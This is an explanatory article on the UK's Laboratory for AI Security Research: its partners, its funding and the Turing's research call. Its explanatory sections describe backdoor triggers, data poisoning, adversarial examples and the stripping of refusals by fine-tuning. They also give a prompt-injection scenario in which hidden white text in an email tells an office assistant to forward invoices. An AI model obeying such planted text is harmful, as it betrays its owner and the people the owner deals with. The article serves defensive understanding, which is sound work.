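# The UK Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) and its partners

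## What the laboratory is and the kinds of attack it studies

The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) is a British public-private partnership. Its members study how people can attack AI systems, how they can use those systems to attack others, and how to defend against both. Pat McFadden, then a senior Cabinet Office minister, announced it at a NATO conference in London on 25 November 2024, with about £8.2 million of government money. LASR brings together existing organisations. *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* (Markson, 2024) lists ten at the launch: six government bodies, two universities, the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI) and an innovation company, Plexal.

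LASR's work is spread across several cities. Doctoral students do research in Oxford, the Turing and Plexal work from London, and a cyber security centre contributes from Belfast. At the launch, McFadden's *Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster's speech to the NATO Cyber Defence Conference* placed the new laboratory "at the University of Oxford". LASR's own news item on the launch (LASR, 2024) quotes the same passage but replaces those words with an ellipsis. The shortened version better describes how the laboratory has operated since.

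No public source shows that LASR is a company, a charity or any other legal body, or that it has a director or staff of its own. The people who work on it work for its partners. David De Roure, a member of University of Oxford staff, is "Oxford's LASR Academic Director" rather than director of the whole laboratory. The university's advertisement *LASR Operations Manager* (2025) offered a grant-funded university post handling contracts, finances and dealings with the funder. A 2026 Alan Turing Institute advertisement for the leader of a new Offensive Security Unit describes the unit as part of the LASR initiative, but the job is a two-year contract at the Turing. General enquiries about LASR go to an email address at Plexal.

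The one apparent exception is LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth*, the "about" page of its website, which lists a chief executive and three other officers. These entries are almost certainly left over from a web designer's template. The biography under one officer's name describes someone called Maria, and the home page still has Latin filler text where research opportunities should be.

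Because the laboratory has no legal identity of its own, anyone judging its results has to work out which papers belong to it. A paper by Turing or Oxford researchers is a LASR paper only if evidence beyond their employer's partnership, such as an acknowledgement of funding, ties it to the programme.

### The partners and their jobs

Four of the ten do most of the visible work. Plexal's *LASR work commences*, an account of the partners' first joint event, calls them delivery partners and lists a task for each. LASR describes the government's job as working with companies to turn research into tools with both civilian and security uses, but does not specify what each department does.

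| Partner | What it is | Its job in LASR |
|---|---|---|
| University of Oxford | University with five science departments and a cyber security policy centre in the programme | Trains a first group of ten doctoral students; studies AI supply chains and national preparedness |
| Alan Turing Institute | National institute for data science and AI, in London | Studies weaknesses in AI models and ways to detect interference; works with other universities |
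| Queen's University Belfast | Home of the Centre for Secure Information Technologies (CSIT), a national centre for cyber security | Runs a hub where companies and academics develop security technology that uses AI |
| Plexal | Innovation company in Stratford, east London | Brings in companies and investors; helps turn research into products |
| GCHQ | Government Communications Headquarters, the signals intelligence agency | No separate public job description; joined LASR's later collaboration with the technology company Cisco |
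| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Part of GCHQ that advises the public and industry | The government's technical authority on cyber security, including that of AI; also in the Cisco collaboration |
| Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) | Foreign ministry | Announced the laboratory jointly with the Cabinet Office |
| Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) | Ministry responsible for AI policy at the launch | No separate public job description |
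| Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) | Research organisation of the Ministry of Defence | No separate public job description |
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | Government body that tests advanced AI models | Works with LASR as a partner |

Lists of LASR's partners differ. Oxford's announcement has eight names and leaves out Dstl and AISI, while the Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)* refers only to "intelligence agencies" where the launch list named GCHQ and the NCSC. These differences don't prove that any partner has left, but they make the launch list of ten a more reliable guide to who signed up than to who is active now.

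The Alan Turing Institute's *Defence and Security Grand Challenge AI Security Call for Proposals 2024* (2024) invited research bids three months before LASR's launch, as part of a multi-year programme with government agencies. At the Turing, at least, LASR gave a name and more partners to work already under way.

LASR is easily confused with two other organisations. The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a directorate of DSIT that tests advanced models and studies serious misuse of them. *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), the ministerial statement announcing its new name, lists LASR among the bodies AISI will work with. LASR Labs is an unrelated London programme that trains people to do AI safety research.

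### Threats to AI and threats from AI

Plexal defines AI security as defending AI models, applications and the systems around them "against harmful actions by adversaries". Security differs from ordinary reliability because it involves an adversary. A navigation app has a reliability fault if it sends drivers down a closed road because its map is old. Pulling a handcart full of switched-on phones along an empty street to make the app report a traffic jam is an attack, and updating the map would not prevent it.

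The definition covers familiar computer crime, such as breaking into the server where a model runs, as well as weaknesses specific to AI. Researchers call the study of these AI-specific weaknesses adversarial machine learning. Plexal adds that AI models often behave with some randomness, so a system that resists an attack once may fail against the same attack the next time. A tester has to consider who would attack the particular system and why, and then try the attack repeatedly.

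Those are all threats *to* AI, but LASR's stated purpose also covers threats *from* AI, in which someone uses an AI system that works as intended to do harm. For example, a criminal might clone a grandson's voice to ask his grandmother for money. McFadden's launch speech was mostly about cyber attacks by Russia and other hostile states, and its short passage on AI dealt with this second kind of threat. His example was North Korea, which the United States had accused of trying to use AI to write malicious software faster and to search for security gaps.

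LASR's research agenda differs from what the speech suggested. *Research powering real-world secure AI deployment* sets out three areas, all mainly about protecting AI: the supply chain behind AI systems, the security of "agentic" AI (systems that take actions through software tools with little human direction), and the computers and networks on which AI runs. An early trade press article, *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security* (2024) on Telecoms.com, called the official announcement "somewhat vague".

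The Turing's Offensive Security Unit is the clearest public sign of work on the other half of the mission. Its task is to design and assess new AI-enabled attack techniques, on the reasoning that defenders cannot prepare for attacks they do not understand. LASR also comes closest to AISI here, since Kyle gave the use of AI in cyber attacks as an example of AISI's concerns.

The distinction becomes less clear with AI agents. If an outsider tricks an AI office assistant that can read its owner's email and make payments, the outsider has attacked an AI system, and the hijacked assistant can then harm anyone its owner deals with. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the NCSC and AISI are working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments usually prepare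 for.

### How the attacks work

Most of these attacks exploit how a model learns. A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, plus a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. To train the model, a computer runs it on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Companies usually fine-tune a model that somebody else has trained, which means training it a little further on their own material, such as a few thousand old customer letters. Since the weights determine what the model does, a thief who copies the file of weights has more or less stolen the model.

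**Data poisoning** means planting material in a model's training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. For example, an email provider's spam filter might learn from the messages that users mark as junk or not junk. A spammer could open several thousand accounts, send them his own adverts and mark every one "not junk". The filter would then learn to let his adverts through, even though he never broke into the provider's systems.

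A **backdoor** is a more selective result of the same trick. Suppose an employer uses a model to rank job applications, and an attacker has added to its training data some applications that contain one odd phrase and have top marks. The model ranks ordinary applicants sensibly but puts anyone who uses the phrase at the top. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal this, because the testers would have to use the phrase by chance. The risk is greatest for language models, which learn from huge amounts of public web text that almost anyone can add to. In 2025, researchers from the Turing, AISI and the AI company Anthropic found that a few hundred planted documents could create a simple backdoor.

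An **adversarial example** changes a model's input rather than its training. A few well-placed stickers on a stop sign can make a car's camera system read it as a speed limit sign, though a human driver would still stop. The same method works on inputs other than images. Plexal's account of the first joint event mentions research at Queen's University Belfast on AI that detects malicious software. To evade this kind of AI, an attacker changes a malicious file just enough to make it look harmless while the program still does its damage.

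Researchers have known about adversarial examples for more than a decade but have not found a general defence. One common approach is to train the model on altered inputs so that it learns to classify them correctly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology warned in the 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* that a system built to resist such inputs may be less accurate on normal ones. For a malware detector, that could mean more false alarms, which staff might start to ignore.

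**Prompt injection** hides instructions in something a model reads. For example, the owner of the office assistant might ask it to summarise the morning's email, and one message might contain a line in white text on a white background telling the assistant to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. The owner cannot see the line, but the assistant can read it and may obey as though the owner had asked. The attack doesn't change the model's weights, and the attacker needs no technical skill beyond writing a sentence.

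A language model receives its owner's request and the contents of the email as one stream of text, with no dependable barrier between them. In December 2025 the NCSC cautioned, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that developers may never be able to eliminate the problem completely. It contrasted prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases that programmers can prevent by keeping commands and data apart. The NCSC advised developers to limit the damage instead, for example by restricting what an assistant can do after it has read material from strangers. The invoices would have been safe if the assistant had been able to read email but not send it.

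**Recovery of training data** means getting a model to reveal text it was trained on. Models are supposed to learn general patterns, but they also memorise some passages word for word. For example, a clinic might fine-tune a model on its past letters so that it can draft new ones. Someone could then type the opening of a typical letter, and the model might complete it with a real patient's name and diagnosis.

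Language models vary greatly in how much they memorise. *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter novel almost whole, but that the largest models tested had not memorised most of the books. Copies and quotations of a famous novel appear all over the web, unlike a single patient's letter, so the clinic's risk is probably lower than the Harry Potter result suggests. There is still some risk, and the clinic could not easily tell which letters the model had memorised.

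**Tampering with the AI supply chain** means interfering with data, software, hardware or ready-made models that an AI system's builder got from someone else. A small travel agency that wants to translate its brochures will download a free translation model rather than train its own, and it has little way of knowing what the uploader did to it. The model might contain a backdoor that someone planted months before the agency downloaded it.

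A downloaded model might also contain ordinary malicious software. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, containing code that gave an attacker a connection to the computer of anyone who loaded them. The site's scanning tool had not flagged either as unsafe. Scanners can look for code of that kind, but a backdoor in the weights is harder to find because it consists of numbers that look like all the others in the file.

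## The November 2024 launch and the public money behind it

Pat McFadden announced LASR at the second NATO Cyber Defence Conference, held at Lancaster House, in a speech that focused on Russia and mentioned none of these attacks by name. He listed Russian attacks on Ukraine's electricity grid and airports, on mobile networks serving millions of people, and on Kyiv's air raid warning system. He said Russian state-aligned groups had claimed at least nine cyber attacks on NATO members. Britain and its partners had also recently exposed Unit 29155, a Russian military unit that was attacking government, financial, transport, energy and health services in NATO countries.

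The first of three improvements he wanted to make to NATO's defences covered AI. He argued that hostile states were already looking for military uses of AI and that North Korea would not be the last to try it, so the allies had to "stay one step ahead in this new AI arms race". He then announced the laboratory in three sentences, but did not explain how its research would keep the allies ahead. The other two improvements were a project to help countries respond to attacks on their critical infrastructure, and better security at British companies.

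One of McFadden's three sentences placed the laboratory "at the University of Oxford". LASR later cut those words when it quoted him, but Plexal kept them in its own announcement. McFadden may have been simplifying the arrangement, because the press release that the Cabinet Office and the FCDO issued that day gives no location for the laboratory and lists Oxford only as one of ten partners. The university claimed "a lead role", in collaboration with the Turing and the government.

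### What the press release promised

The same day, ADS, the trade association for British aerospace and defence companies, posted almost the whole press release as *UK launches LASR at NATO Cyber Defence Conference* (2024). Besides the ten partners, the two departments promised a "catalytic" funding model and cooperation with like-minded countries, starting with NATO members and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

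The press release also quotes McFadden on "opportunities for intelligence agencies to collect, analyse and produce more useful intelligence", a remark missing from the published text of his speech. Using AI to improve intelligence work is a different aim from protecting AI systems, and it is not among the three research areas that LASR later published. In the same release, Stephen Doughty, the FCDO minister for Europe and North America, gave a third version of the laboratory's purpose. He wanted it to "enhance AI security" and help detect and deter adversaries who would misuse AI.

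"Catalytic" is a common word in government funding. It means the government pays a fairly small amount first, in the hope that others will then put in more.

LASR's money came from the Integrated Security Fund, a cross-government fund for national security projects. The fund's annual report for 2024-25 describes programmes that try out a solution so that government departments can then adopt it "at scale" (Integrated Security Fund, 2025). It treats outside money as a further benefit, which programmes have often attracted from international partners and, in cyber security, from companies. For LASR, the Cabinet Office and the FCDO put company investment first, and Markson reported that they encouraged industry to invest in the partnership "to support future research".

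LASR succeeds as a trial for government if a department takes it into its permanent budget, and as a way to bring in private money if companies pay. The public record so far does not clearly show that either has happened.

### Why the foreign ministry leads

A week after the launch, a member of Parliament asked which department would be responsible for the laboratory. Doughty (2024) replied on 11 December, in *Laboratory for AI Security Research*, that departments had developed the idea jointly and that LASR was "an FCDO-led ISF programme" (ISF is the Integrated Security Fund).

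The fund's origins and spending help explain this arrangement. The government created the fund by combining an older one for conflict and stability work overseas with domestic schemes such as the National Cyber Programme. The FCDO still handles most of the money, and spent £779 million of the fund's £965 million (81%) in 2024-25, according to the annual report. Much of that went on overseas aid and peacekeeping contributions, but even without the aid the FCDO's share was 75%.

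There are probably two other reasons, though ministers do not appear to have given them publicly. GCHQ, the partner closest to the subject, operates under the authority of the Foreign Secretary. The government also wanted to work with allies from the start, which is the FCDO's usual work. It announced LASR at a NATO conference that Doughty attended.

The arrangement spreads responsibility thinly. Cabinet Office ministers answer to Parliament for the fund as a whole, the FCDO leads the programme, and DSIT was in charge of AI policy. In December 2024 a member of the House of Lords asked what assessment the government had made of LASR's potential for the public and private sectors. Answering for DSIT in *Laboratory for AI Security Research*, Vallance (2025) described how AISI was working with LASR and the NCSC, "coordinating where there are shared objectives", but did not assess LASR itself.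 It may have been too early to do so. A few weeks before, Doughty had told the Commons, in answer to a question about the Strategic Defence Review, that the programme "has only just started its work".

### The money, year by year

Ministers have announced £15.22 million for LASR, with £8.22 million in November 2024 and a further £7 million in May 2025. Reports of the first sum vary only because of rounding. McFadden said £8.2 million in his speech, Markson wrote £8 million, and Horton (2024) wrote "more than £8 million" in *Laboratory for AI Security Research to drive innovation in UK national security*.

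The government has not published a schedule showing which year either sum belongs to. Its financial year runs from April to March, and until 2026 the Integrated Security Fund allocated its money one year at a time, so the £8.22 million most likely belonged to 2024-25. But only four months of that year remained after the launch, a short time to spend £8 million. Some of the money may have paid for work that began earlier, since the Turing had invited research bids that August, or partners may have received grants in advance. An Oxford doctorate usually takes three or four years, so the doctoral students needed either advance payment or a promise of later money.

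The second sum is harder to date. In a speech on 7 May 2025, *Cyber is a poster child for growth*, McFadden committed an extra £7 million to LASR's research "over the next financial year" (McFadden, 2025). The 2025-26 financial year had begun in April, so on a literal reading he meant 2026-27.

He more likely meant 2025-26. In the same speech he promised £8 million for a Ukrainian cyber defence programme "over the next year", which plainly meant the year then starting. The fund also had no settled budget for 2026-27 at that point, so a £7 million commitment for that year would have been unusual. Six months later, in November 2025, the security minister was still promising to announce allocations for the later years "in due course".

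That minister, Dan Jarvis, gave the fund's allocations for 2025-26 in a written statement to Parliament, *Tuesday 18th November 2025* (2025). His second statement, *Tuesday 10th February 2026* (2026), covers the next three years. Neither lists LASR separately, but its funding most likely falls under the "cyber and tech" line in each.

| Financial year | Government money announced for LASR | The fund's money for all cyber and tech work |
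|---|---|---|
| 2024-25 | £8.22 million (probable year) | £124.6 million spent |
| 2025-26 | £7 million (probable year) | £99.0 million allocated |
| 2026-27 | No published figure | £118.5 million allocated |
| 2027-28 | No published figure | £107.5 million allocated |
| 2028-29 | No published figure | £100.5 million allocated |

If the probable years are right, LASR took about 7% of the fund's cyber and tech money in each of its first two years. Nobody outside government can tell whether it has kept that share. The cyber and tech budget grew by a fifth in 2026-27, which left room to keep funding LASR, but the fund is holding back 20% of its allocations for the following two years in case priorities change. Since April 2026, each of the fund's nine priorities has had a cross-government board that decides what to pay for, and the cyber and tech board presumably now decides on LASR's funding.

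Secrecy may explain some of the gap. Jarvis noted in the 2025 statement that the published table left out activity exempt from publication. The Integrated Security Fund (2026) publishes summaries of its programmes but withholds some because the work is sensitive, and no summary for LASR appears to be public. It is at least as likely that LASR is one item inside a larger cyber programme, since ministers have publicised the laboratory too widely to be hiding its existence.

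LASR continued into 2026-27. In March 2026 it posted a call on the security of AI supply chains, with a July deadline. This is weak evidence of government money because Plexal names the technology company Cisco as the call's sponsor. The Turing's 2026 advertisement for a head of its Offensive Security Unit is better evidence, because someone expected to be able to pay a two-year salary into 2028.

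### Who received it and what industry added

The government has not published how it divided either sum, and there is no public figure for what Oxford, the Turing, Queen's University Belfast or Plexal received, or for what the government partners received, if anything. The fund's annual report breaks down spending by department but does not list GCHQ or the NCSC separately, so an outsider could not trace a payment to them. McFadden promised the £7 million specifically for research, so Plexal's work with companies may have been funded separately or from the first round.

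There is no figure for industry's contribution either. Cisco is the only company that LASR credits as a backer in its public calls. It became a partner in May 2025, and LASR lists it alongside the government as a supporter of a 2025 programme on agentic AI. Neither LASR nor Plexal gives an amount for this support, which could be cash, staff time, equipment or a room for an event.

Outsiders cannot assess whether the catalytic model is working. University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership* describes the government money as "expected to attract substantial industry participation". Two years after the launch, one large company, Cisco, has publicly joined, for an undisclosed amount. The government never set a public target, such as a pound of private money for each pound of its own, so there would be no benchmark for Cisco's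 contribution even if the company disclosed it.

### What the government reported in May 2025

McFadden announced the second sum at CyberUK, the government's annual cyber security conference, held that year in Manchester. Criminals had just attacked the retailers Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Harrods. He told delegates that the government was declassifying an intelligence assessment that AI would make cyber attacks more frequent and more intense, but his main theme was that cyber security could be a source of economic growth.

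He then reported what LASR had paid for since November:

- ten doctorates at Oxford;
- an in-house team of nine researchers at the Turing;
- research at eight other universities, of which he named Queen's University Belfast and Lancaster.

The ten doctorates match the number Oxford promised at the launch, so the government can show that it did what it announced on this point. At most seven of the eight universities were new to the partnership, because Queen's University Belfast was a founding partner. Some of their projects may also have come from the Turing's earlier call for bids.

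Everything on the list is a person or institution that LASR had funded. McFadden mentioned no discovery, publication or tool. That is reasonable less than six months after a launch, when a new doctoral student would barely have chosen a topic, but the list is evidence of spending rather than results. It also leaves open how far the work had got, because a university can count a doctorate as funded before the student arrives.

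In November he had said the laboratory's job was to assess the impact of AI on national security, but in May he said it was to speed up research into "how AI can protect our national security". Taken literally, that means using AI as a defence, for example to spot intruders on a network, whereas most of LASR's published research agenda concerns defending AI itself. The speech was probably just loosely worded, but a reader who knew LASR only from its minister would have had trouble guessing what its researchers worked on. The trade association techUK's *Government announces that cyber will be a target for growth* (2025) repeated the figures of eight universities and £7 million without giving a year for the money or describing the research.

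### Was it enough?

The launch attracted little published criticism. The sharpest came the next day in a Telecoms.com article, *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security*, which complained of vagueness and remarked that the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, "seems to cover a lot of the same ground". It also treated the new laboratory as a tacit admission that international promises on AI were worth little, referring specifically to the Bletchley Declaration, a pledge on safe AI that 28 countries had signed a year earlier. This last argument is weak, because a country can sign an agreement and still prepare for others to break it.

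The complaint about vagueness holds up better, because ministers gave several different purposes within six months. On overlap, Vallance in effect conceded that AISI and LASR share some objectives, but said they coordinate. Their main jobs do differ, since AISI tests advanced models for the government, while LASR mostly funds university research, training and work with companies.

The funding could also be criticised as too small, particularly by anyone who took the talk of an arms race seriously. The £8.22 million was less than 1% of what the Integrated Security Fund spent in 2024-25. In May 2025 McFadden promised slightly more to the Ukrainian cyber programme than to LASR. DSIT gave AISI £66 million for 2025-26, more than nine times LASR's £7 million, if that £7 million was for the same year. LASR's two sums together come to less than a quarter of AISI's budget for that year.

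Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported a £240 million settlement for AISI, and DSIT plans to provide £60 million of this a year from 2026-27 to 2029-30.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to LASR. AISI has to pay its own staff and keep up with the newest models, while LASR funds institutions that already have buildings, computers and professors. A doctoral student also costs far less than an experienced AI engineer. The published sums exclude any time GCHQ and NCSC staff give to the work, which could be worth a good deal.

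The government justifies LASR as a trial. The Integrated Security Fund is supposed to back risky, experimental projects, and a department that is unsure whether an idea will work should spend £8 million on it before it spends £80 million. That is a good argument for a small first payment but a weaker one for funding in later years, because somebody has to decide at the end of a trial whether to expand it, hand it over or stop. The government has not announced any such decision, and it has published no budget for LASR beyond the £7 million. The Oxford students' doctorates should run until about 2028 or 2029, so they will probably still be at work after the last year for which the government has published any funding.

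## The research questions in the Alan Turing Institute's 2024 call

The most detailed public list of research questions connected with LASR is older than the laboratory. In August 2024 the Alan Turing Institute invited British universities to bid for short research projects on AI security. Its 16-page call, *Defence & Security Grand Challenge* (2024), lists 39 numbered topics under five themes. LASR's own website describes each of its three research areas in a couple of sentences.

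### What the Turing offered

Each project could receive £50,000 to £200,000, excluding VAT, for three to six months of work. The Turing paid the full cost, including the university's overheads, whereas Britain's research councils normally pay 80%. Companies and foreign universities could not apply.

The Alan Turing Institute gave applicants twelve days, including a bank holiday, to respond to the call, which opened on 21 August and closed on 2 September. It planned to announce the winners on 16 September. Six-month projects had to start by 1 October, and every project had to finish by 31 March 2025, the last day of the government's financial year. Universities had to confirm that they already employed the researchers. Bidders could propose a further year of work, to March 2026, but the Turing did not promise to pay for it. These terms favoured groups that already worked on AI security and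 had somebody free that autumn.

Two of the call's conditions are unusual. A theorist had to lead each project, because the Turing wanted analytical solutions, which it thought had "more strategic worth than experimental results". It did not explain why, but one plausible reason is that companies replace their models every few months. An experiment on one model may not apply to the next, while a proof about a whole class of models would still hold. The Turing also encouraged researchers to report dead ends, which academics rarely publish. A well-documented failure can be as useful as a modest success to an agency deciding what to try next.

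The emphasis on theory fits awkwardly with the rest of the document. General theorems about modern AI models are hard to prove, especially in six months. The Turing also said the programme aimed at "deployable machine learning solutions", and several of its topics called for literature surveys or practical tests that need little theoretical expertise. Assessors weighted five criteria equally, but only significance had a minimum score. That criterion covered relevance to the call and likely impact, so a proposal for an elegant proof on a side issue would have failed.

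### The evidence that ties the call to LASR

McFadden launched LASR twelve weeks after the call closed. His two speeches, LASR's website and the Turing's page about the laboratory do not mention the call, so neither the government nor the Turing appears to have publicly confirmed that the projects belong to LASR. The circumstantial evidence that they do is fairly strong, though.

Some of the same organisations worked on both the call and LASR. The call does not name the government agencies involved, but The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) lists GCHQ and Dstl, both LASR partners, among the institute's partners in defence and security. The NCSC probably helped to write the call, since a passage on the costs of security measures cites a 2024 NCSC paper and then refers to its findings as "our research".

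Plexal, another LASR partner, borrowed from the same text. Its undated notice, *AI Security Challenge*, sought companies to work on model security, data security, learning security, and AI and cyber security, which are four of the Turing's five themes, with the same names and in the same order. Both organisations wrote that they were interested in testing "real-world solutions" with datasets "where possible". Plexal added that it would "very soon" reveal a new AI security project, which was almost certainly LASR. The notice appears to have been for recruiting companies to a programme whose university work was already under way.

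The call also matches the Turing's role in LASR. In December 2024 Plexal described the Turing's job as detecting interference in AI models and building safeguards against misuse, and the call covers both. LASR makes the Turing responsible for "programmes of curated research in academia". In May 2025 McFadden credited LASR with research at eight universities besides Oxford, funded "since November". The Turing allowed four-month projects to start as late as 2 December and three-month projects as late as 7 January, so some of its awards could fit even a literal reading of his words.

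Most of the university research that McFadden counted therefore probably came from this call. This is less certain for Queen's University Belfast, a founding partner that may have had its own funding.

### The themes, and how to notice a tampered model

| Theme | Topics | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Model security | 8 | Whether the way a model is built makes it easier to attack |
| Data security | 7 | Protecting training data, and recognising material that AI has made or altered |
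| Learning security | 6 | Weaknesses that arise during training, and safeguards added at that stage |
| AI and cyber security | 8 | Compressed models, monitoring, the origins of models, and the people who use them |
| Cyber security tests and safeguards | 10 | How well advanced models can hack, and how well their safeguards work |

Under model security, the Turing asked whether a defender could detect an attacker's changes to a model's weights "from the model behaviour alone". Many customers need this because they use a model over the internet and never see its weights. They could ask the model the same few thousand questions every week and look for changed answers. This would catch clumsy interference but almost certainly miss a backdoor. If the trigger is a four-word phrase from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10 million billion possible phrases, and a tester trying a million every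 second would need more than 300 years to try them all.

The Turing suggested borrowing from methods that detect when a model's inputs have drifted away from its training data, for example when a model trained on summer images is first given images of snow. An attack may be harder to detect than this kind of drift, because the attacker can choose the alteration that is hardest to notice. One example on the call's reading list is ImpNet, a 2024 paper by Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues. Its title describes backdoors in compiled neural networks as "blackbox-undetectable". Compiling converts a finished model into a form that runs efficiently on particular hardware, so someone could check the original weights carefully, find nothing wrong, and still run a compiled copy with a backdoor in it.

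At least some interference therefore leaves no useful trace in behaviour, and the practical question is how much more a defender can find with access to the weights. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which presents the results of a large American research programme that worked on this for years, covers two main techniques. In weight analysis, researchers look for statistical signs of a backdoor in the weights themselves, usually by comparing many clean models with many tampered ones. In trigger inversion, they pick an output, such as "top-rated applicant", and search for the smallest addition that pushes almost any input towards it. If a very small addition works, it may be a planted trigger.

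The programme produced test datasets that other researchers now use widely, but its final report still describes detection and removal as difficult and calls for more research. The report recommends defences at every stage of the AI supply chain so that security does not depend on a single check. Weight analysis requires access to a model's weights, and trigger inversion is much easier with that access. Detection is harder for a customer who sees only the model's answers, and the Turing's question about this case remains mostly open.

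### Protecting data and building in safeguards

Under data security, the Turing asked what guarantees could protect training data from later attacks while a model's performance and computing requirements "remain reasonable". The best-known guarantee is differential privacy. For example, a clinic that fine-tunes a model on its patients' letters can add random noise during training so that any one letter has little influence on the finished model. A number called epsilon (ε) limits that influence. For every possible result of the training, the probability with the letter included is at most e^ε times the probability without it, and vice versa.

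Suppose an attacker starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the clinic used a certain patient's letter. With ε = 0.1, nothing the attacker learns from the model can justify raising that estimate above about 52.5%. The limit rises to 73% with ε = 1 and 99.97% with ε = 8, which gives almost no protection.

A smaller ε requires more noise, which generally makes the model worse at drafting letters. The level of protection can be calculated exactly, but the loss of quality depends on the clinic's data and on what it wants the model to do. This makes it hard to define "reasonable" in the question.

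The learning security theme covered similar topics from the attacker's side, including the recovery of training data from a model's weights. It also covered homomorphic encryption, a way to compute on data without decrypting it, which the Turing described as not yet practical for large modern models. Its most ambitious topic was whether developers could build safeguards into the learning process.

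Developers usually train a model on a large amount of text first and teach it to refuse dangerous requests afterwards. Anyone with a copy of the weights can fine-tune the model on examples in which it complies, and the refusals tend to disappear. A safeguard that shaped what the model learned during its initial training might be harder to remove, but useful and harmful skills overlap. For example, a model that can find flaws in a program for its owner to fix can also find them for an attacker.

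### Rounding a model's weights

The AI and cyber security theme included a question about quantisation, which means storing a model's weights with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper or smaller hardware. Quantised models suit phones, household devices and the sensors in factories and power stations. The Turing noted that the evidence was mixed on whether they resist direct attack better or worse than the originals. It asked whether researchers could formally derive a relationship between quantisation and resistance to attack, and under what conditions it would hold.

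A classifier with only two weights can show the effect. Suppose a factory takes two measurements of each component, *a* and *b*, and calculates the score 0.74*a* − 0.26*b*. The component passes if the score is above zero. A component that measures (2, 1) scores 0.74 × 2 − 0.26 × 1 = 1.22, so it passes.

On a graph of *a* against *b*, the points that score exactly zero form a straight line, the decision boundary. An attacker who wants the component to fail has to shift its measurements across that line. The smallest shift that reaches the line is the perpendicular distance to it, which for a classifier of this kind is the score divided by the length of the weight vector. That length is √(0.74² + 0.26²), or about 0.784, so the distance is 1.22 ÷ 0.784, or about 1.56.

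Rounding each weight to the nearest 0.5 changes the classifier to 0.5*a* − 0.5*b*. The score for (2, 1) falls to 0.5, and the length of the weight vector becomes 0.707, so the distance is now 0.5 ÷ 0.707, or about 0.71. The component still passes, so an ordinary test on it would not reveal the problem, but the attacker needs a shift less than half as large as before. For example, changing the measurements to (1.4, 1.6) makes the rounded classifier reject the component, with a score of −0.1, while the original would still pass it, with a score of 0.62.

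Rounding has turned the boundary line, which helps some inputs and harms others. A component at (1, −2) ends up further from the line than before, at 2.12 instead of 1.61. One at (1, 2) lies between the old line and the new one, so it changes from pass to fail without any attacker. Coarser rounding does not always make things worse, either, as the same component at (2, 1) shows:

| Weights rounded to the nearest | Rounded weights | Score for (2, 1) | Distance to the boundary |
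|---|---|---|---|
| Not rounded | 0.74 and −0.26 | 1.22 | 1.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 and −0.25 | 1.25 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The coarsest version is the hardest to fool at this point, but only because it ignores *b*, which would make it a poor inspector. Researchers have seen similar unevenness in real networks. *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (2025) cites a finding by Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner that robustness to adversarial attacks does not rise or fall steadily with the number of bits per weight. It also cites Gorsline, Smith and Merkel, who suggested that quantisation makes almost no difference to accuracy at a certain strength of attack.

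Rounding each weight to the nearest multiple of *s* moves it by at most *s*/2, so the two-weight classifier's score for an input (*a*, *b*) can change by at most (*s*/2) × (|*a*| + |*b*|). With *s* = 0.5 and the input (2, 1), the limit is 0.75. The score fell by 0.72, which is close to the worst case.

The limit is much less useful for realistic models. It grows with every extra input, and a small colour photograph may contain 150,000 numbers. In practice most of the rounding errors cancel out, so the worst case is far from the usual result. Deep networks add another difficulty, because each layer can magnify or shrink the errors that reach it. *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* describes a method for limiting, during quantisation, how far a network can magnify small changes. This helps developers build sturdier networks but gives no general rule for existing ones.

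Experiments since the call have been more favourable to quantisation than the example suggests. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) tested language models that write computer code. In one case, capitalising the "p" in "python" and adding the word "the" made the original model fail, while its quantised versions still gave correct answers. One proposed explanation is that rounding acts like a small amount of noise, which discourages a model from relying on fragile details. This is plausible, but the experiments have not settled it. A method that helps with accidental-looking changes in wording may do little against a determined attacker.

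*Breaking TinyML* (2026) deals with the small devices that worried the Turing. It cites Costa and colleagues, who found that networks with 8-bit weights running on such devices resisted some attacks better than the full-precision originals. An 8-bit weight can take 256 values, so the rounding is far finer than in the factory example. *Breaking TinyML* criticises the tests for reusing attacks designed for ordinary networks and ignoring hardware-specific weaknesses, which a real attacker would look for.

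Quantisation does not necessarily weaken a model, but the formal relationship that the Turing wanted still seems to be missing. Until someone finds one, it makes sense to test the quantised model itself, with attacks designed for it.

### Tracing a model's family and watching it work

Under the same theme, the Turing asked how a user could build or check the "family tree" of a model whose supply chain nobody can vouch for. For example, the travel agency that downloaded a free translation model might want to check a claim by the uploader that it is a well-known company's model with some extra training on tourist brochures.

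If the well-known model is also public, the agency can subtract one set of weights from the other. Ordinary fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so two related models should be much closer to each other than two models that different companies trained from scratch. Explaining the remaining differences is harder. The Turing wanted to know whether honest fine-tuning and planting a backdoor leave different patterns in a model's file. It also asked how far anyone could verify that a model had learned from the dataset its maker named.

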